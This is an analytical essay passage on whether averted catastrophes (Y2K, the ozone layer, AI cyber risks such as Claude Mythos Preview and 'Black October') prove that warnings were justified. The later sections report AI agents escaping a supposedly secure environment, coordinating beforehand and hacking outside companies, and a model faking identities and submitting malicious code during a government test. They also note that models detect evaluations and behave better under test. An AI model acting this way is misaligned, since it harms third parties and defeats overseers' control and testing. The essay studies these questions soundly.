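Quiggin also argued that people should have known by mid-1999 that the danger was small. Gartner had estimated that about 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed so far, his best estimate was that none would fail in 2000 either. This argument is weaker than the comparison between countries because, as Brown and Campbell noted, early failures often affected forecasting and scheduling, which mattered less than the systems that ran an organisation from day to day.

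### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of the repair work often say that other countries depended less on computers. According to the E-Commerce Times, the Cooperation Center cited the "limited use of digital controls in most infrastructures" before the new year. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in developing countries were often analogue and had little to go wrong. This is a good explanation for poor countries, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that countries with older computers should have had more trouble with two-digit dates. The Senate committee admitted that little was known about how automated other countries were, so the explanation is poorly documented for the countries that matter most. The dire forecasts about those countries had little basis for the same reason.

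A second explanation is that late starters benefited from other people's repairs and testing. Software companies supplied corrected versions to customers everywhere, and multinational firms repaired the systems in their foreign offices. Early testers also found out which machines were safe. For example, engineers tested lifts for about a year before concluding that lifts had no problem, so later starters could ignore them. The Cooperation Center reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and eventually only a few cents. Thomas gives the same figures in nearly the same words, so his lecture is probably not independent support for them.

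Quiggin replied that if relying on repairs made by others worked so well, Australia should have waited too. His argument is hard to rebut for a country of Australia's size, or for a small firm anywhere. Not every country could have waited, though, because somebody had to do the early testing and write the tools.

Other countries may also have done more work at the last minute than outsiders noticed. The Senate committee suggested that forecasters had underestimated the repairs made in November and December 1999. Some organisations set their clocks back, while others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff available. This explanation is plausible, but the committee gave no measurements of how much work was done.

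In 1999, Sweden spent about $318 on Y2K per telephone line, the United States $195, Italy $97, Venezuela $38 and Bulgaria $2, according to Cooperation Center figures that Thomas quotes. Italy therefore spent a substantial amount, although the figures leave out the large sums that Americans had spent in earlier years. The Cooperation Center said the real differences between countries were smaller than they appeared, and the number of telephone lines is only a crude guide to the number of computers. Even so, the 159-fold gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, with no matching gap in serious failures, still supports Quiggin's argument.

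The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests, because they showed directly what an unrepaired machine would do and did not depend on comparing countries. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. The next year, a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

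Testing also showed that some fears were exaggerated. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and 4% of those had faults, or about three controllers in all. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

A failed test does not show how much harm the fault would have caused. The Swedish reactor shut down, which is costly but much safer than running out of control. Chrysler's staff could presumably have opened the gates by hand. The Cooperation Center itself complained that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

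### Real fault, useful repairs, uncertain value

Y2K raises three separate questions, each with different evidence: whether the fault was real, whether repairs prevented serious harm and whether the spending was proportionate. People often argue instead as if Y2K had to be either a disaster averted or a hoax.

The fault was certainly real. Engineers reproduced it in tests, and it caused failures before and after the date change.

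Repairs probably prevented serious harm in large organisations that depended on dates, such as banks, payroll offices and benefit agencies. Koskinen said Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computerised systems would have stopped without repairs. That is a second-hand estimate from an official defending his own programme, but Quiggin, looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, largely agrees that work on critical systems in big organisations was a success. There is much less reason to believe that repairs prevented the collapse of society, because the tests of embedded chips and the experience of less prepared countries both count against that claim.

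It is much harder to say whether the spending was proportionate, and Quiggin's case is strongest on this question. Some of the waste is well documented. He recalled that a government body on whose board he served received advice to check even its microwave ovens, and Thomas says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but mainly because the danger had looked serious in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair defence of starting the work, but it does not show that the later spending was worth the money. Quiggin found no proper cost-benefit analysis by either the Australian or the American government.

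Fix on failure would have saved money in many offices, but it works only when people notice the failure. The hospital screening system kept producing believable but wrong results, and by the time anyone noticed the error, it was too late for some families.

Managers had good reason to spend too much. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who paid for unnecessary repairs could always credit them for the quiet outcome, while one who did nothing risked blame and a lawsuit. Koskinen defended the spending on much the same grounds, saying that after a major failure no manager could have excused himself by pointing to the money he had saved.

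### The ozone layer

Scientists have far better evidence that a disaster was averted in the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British researchers reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later, measurements from a research aircraft showed that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose. The chlorine came mainly from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Satellite measurements have since shown less chlorine over Antarctica and less destruction of ozone, though the hole still opens each year.

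No one could observe a world without the treaty, so in 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated one in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065, and the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer across the northern mid-latitudes.

The 3% growth rate is a guess about what companies would have done, and some might have cut production without a treaty. But the model's chemistry comes from laboratory work and observations of the real atmosphere, so the estimate does not depend on the fact that disaster never came. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for a world without Y2K repairs. People have still dismissed the ozone warnings despite this evidence, as the commentator Matt Walsh did with the ozone hole in 2022, thirteen years after the simulation was made public.

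## Artificial intelligence: how an averted catastrophe would be judged

Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. People who share this worry sometimes expect AI warnings to meet the same fate as those about Y2K. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Warnings about it lead to research, regulation or restraint.
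3. These measures work, and no catastrophe happens.
4. The public decides that the warnings were alarmist and drops the safeguards.

Versions of this argument appear in blog posts and forum discussions about AI safety. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that someone who repeatedly warns of a danger will seem wrong every time until it arrives, and by then people will have stopped listening. In his version, the early warnings seem wrong because the danger has not arrived yet, so the argument does not depend on anyone having prevented it.

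The second step has the most evidence. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later delayed training its next model by six weeks, as Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*.

The other steps are more speculative. On the first, the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet permanently escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways. The third step is a guess about measures that nobody has tested against a catastrophe. The fourth assumes that people will treat AI as they treated Y2K and the ozone layer.

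### No date, and perhaps no witnesses

Unlike the Y2K warnings, most AI warnings don't expire on a known date. Alexander defends such warnings with the example of a patient who keeps raising his dose of an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed each time only that the next dose might be the dangerous one, so the earlier warnings were not failed predictions.

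The higher the risk a forecaster announced, the more trust she should lose after a quiet period. Suppose someone is evenly undecided between a sceptic who says there is no risk and a forecaster who says the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year. After five years without a catastrophe, their belief in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 47%. If she had said 50% a year, it should fall to about 3%. If she gave no figure and no date, the quiet years can hardly count against her, which is a good reason to give her less weight from the start.

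Alexander accepts that his defence works only when a danger grows along some scale and must arrive eventually, so it would not excuse someone who predicts a dictatorship at every election. He thinks AI qualifies because it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems in the year 2500. He was right about hacking, which AI models can already do. But this does not mean that AI must eventually become able to destroy humanity, which is what the gravest warnings are about.

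People also disagree about which precautions would work. Y2K engineers could test a repaired machine by setting its clock forward, but no comparable test exists for an AI catastrophe. If a decade passes without one, people who trust the precautions and people who doubt them can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions.

Extinction would also leave nobody to record that a warning had been right. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines one civilisation that spends heavily on deflecting asteroids and another that spends nothing. The first suffers no impacts and considers its policy a success. The second also considers its policy a success, until an asteroid destroys it. If the risk of such an impact were 1% a year, about 37 in every 100 unprotected civilisations would survive a century, all with no impacts on record.

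Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. On the ordinary calculation, a century of survival is still evidence of safety, because survival was certain without the risk and only 37% likely with it. Others reply that survivors could never have observed anything else, so they can infer little from it. On either view, the careful civilisation has better evidence, because it tracked the asteroids that it deflected. The problem of missing witnesses also applies only to extinction, since a disaster that killed a million people would leave many survivors who could say who had predicted it.

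### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 50 took part initially, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

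The restriction implied a forecast that attackers would do serious damage if they got such a model before defenders had made repairs. The software developer Simon Willison found this believable and titled his 2026 post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected marketing. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an expert who said it "smells overhyped to me" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

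Joseph Crawford was reminded of GPT-2, an early text-writing model. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages. Many people thought this overcautious at the time, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Two computer science graduates published their own replication of the full model in August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

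The GPT-2 case is unusually easy to judge because OpenAI later released the full model, so people could see what happened. The model caused no obvious disaster, which means the delay is unlikely to have prevented one. OpenAI's warning was too early for GPT-2 but reasonable about where the technology was going. The International AI Safety Report says that people now use AI-generated text and images for scams, fraud and blackmail, though it has little data on how often.

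The evidence on Mythos Preview is more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and called it "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had drawn complaints of alarmism for his video about the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50".

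In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured how well models write exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because the results they used came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

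Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype.

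The number of disclosed flaws kept rising, reaching about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). These figures measure how much defenders found but not how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used, just as a failed Y2K test did not show how much damage the fault would have done.

### What happened in October

In October, researchers using another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. One flaw let an attacker take over the computer behind a website. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening* that the plan was to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but somebody broke the embargo more than six hours early. A surge of hacking followed. In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (2026), Olle Häggström called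 these probably the worst few days for cybersecurity the world had seen. People began to speak of "Black October", which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

These events are good evidence for the general warning that AI would uncover serious flaws faster than people could repair them. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's decision in April, because the model involved came from a different company and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone six months earlier. They also raise doubt about how much the head start achieved, because if the PHP flaws already existed in April, then either nobody had used Mythos Preview to check PHP or Mythos Preview had missed them.

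Later evidence could help show whether the warning was justified. Researchers could run older models on the April version of the code with the same budget. If those models find the same flaws, the restriction kept little from attackers that they could not already get. Investigators could also compare attacks on software that Anthropic's partners checked with attacks on similar unchecked software, though many of the partners are large companies with good security anyway. Epoch AI predicted that wide access to these abilities would cause a big increase in successful attacks unless people repaired flaws much faster. If models as capable as Mythos Preview become common, repairs stay slow and attacks do not increase, the warning was exaggerated.

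### The flood that did not come

Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. In 1954, Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that beings from space had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December. Her followers gathered at her house to wait for flying saucers to rescue them. No saucers came and there was no flood. Early on the 21st, Martin said she had received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light.

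Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, psychologists who had joined the group under false pretences, described these events in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They reported that many of the believers became more committed after the failure and started looking for converts. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns how people cope when their beliefs conflict with the evidence.

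Critics can say that the AI argument has the same form as Martin's message, since in both, the people who warned of a catastrophe get the credit when it doesn't happen.

The story about the believers may be wrong. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the group had sought converts for months before the date, and that Martin recanted and the group dissolved soon afterwards. Riecken had let the members treat him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin began writing the message about the light. On this account, a researcher studying how believers excuse a failed prophecy helped produce the excuse. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, noted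 that if Kelly is right, the psychologists' own prediction failed and they kept promoting it, much as they said the cult had done.

Kelly also cites several studies of other groups in which failed prophecies weakened belief. This suggests that "our faith prevented it" persuades fewer people than the book implied. But the logical objection does not depend on how Martin's followers behaved, because a forecaster can offer the excuse whether or not anyone accepts it.

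AI researchers can answer part of the objection. Nobody could test whether light stops floods, but an engineer can test whether a repair closes a flaw in a program. Martin also named her remedy only after the deadline, while AI researchers ask for theirs in advance. These differences matter a good deal for something like Project Glasswing, but much less for a claim that regulation prevented human extinction, because nobody knows how to test that claim. Someone who makes such a claim without ever having said what would prove them wrong is in much the same position as Martin.

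### Have the warnings already failed?

Some critics think AI warnings have already proved false, and that prevention doesn't explain why. According to Alexander, opponents of a Californian AI safety bill argued that safety advocates had worried about models trained with a hundredth of the computing power the bill covered, and then a tenth, and that both had turned out to be safe.

His answer is that the advocates were in the position of the doctor with the experimental drug. Defenders add that hardly any credible researcher predicted a catastrophe from a particular early model. Many asked for tests, which is different from predicting that the model would fail them. This reply is mostly fair, but it does not cover people who called for strict rules on weak models. They overestimated how soon the rules would be needed, and critics can reasonably hold that against them.

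In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and lists predictions of famine, overpopulation and the end of cheap oil. He also cites a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and notes that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. He does not ask how many more would have died without lockdowns and vaccines. Yet he considers nuclear war a real danger, and credits countries with reducing it by dismantling weapons. His list shows that frightening predictions are often wrong, which is a reason to start with some doubt about warnings on AI, but not proof that they are wrong.

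### Evidence short of catastrophe

Forecasters can make their warnings easier to judge by saying in advance what they expect to see well before any catastrophe, most simply with dated forecasts. Mowshowitz says that at a small conference in mid-October, many people predicted that AI would make the internet severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. The PHP attacks came about a week later. This is only modest evidence in the forecasters' favour, because Mowshowitz published the prediction after the attacks had begun, and some people at the conference had feared much worse, including disruption to power and water.

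Forecasters can name indicators to watch, as warning analysts do with troop movements. The International AI Safety Report tracks several, including how long a task AI agents can complete on their own and how often models detect that someone is testing them. In early 2026, agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If such measures stopped rising for several years, warnings that depend on rapid progress would be less credible.

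Capability tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous before anyone uses it that way, but not how likely such use is. Their results are also harder to trust when a model detects that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it would in real use.

Real incidents avoid some of these problems, and many occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the agents had communicated with one another beforehand, and Anthropic's agents had also hacked into outside companies. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 "loss-of-control incidents" (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

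Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project during a British government test in July, as Arghire (2026) describes in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

These incidents show that AI agents can escape environments their developers thought secure, and that they will sometimes deceive people and attack strangers' computers to complete a task. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for cases in which people have no clear way to regain control, and in these incidents people regained it. The incidents also do not show that a model sought power for itself or could have caused enough damage to threaten humanity.

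People can also read the same incident in opposite ways. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that one person will call a near miss alarming while another will say nothing bad happened. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines that terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon and AI companies respond by arguing that they must hurry to build better defences. Someone who already expects catastrophe can be just as selective, treating every malfunction as a sign of it. Both sides would be easier to believe if they had said beforehand which incidents would change their minds.

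Governments may have to act before they have conclusive evidence of a risk. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. The paradox of warning makes early action even harder, because a measure that works may later look unnecessary.

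Linford reports that Anthropic has asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help build their successors. If Congress agrees and nothing goes wrong, that alone will not show whether the wait was needed. Testing the models during the wait might show this, especially if Anthropic and its critics agree beforehand on which results would count as dangerous.
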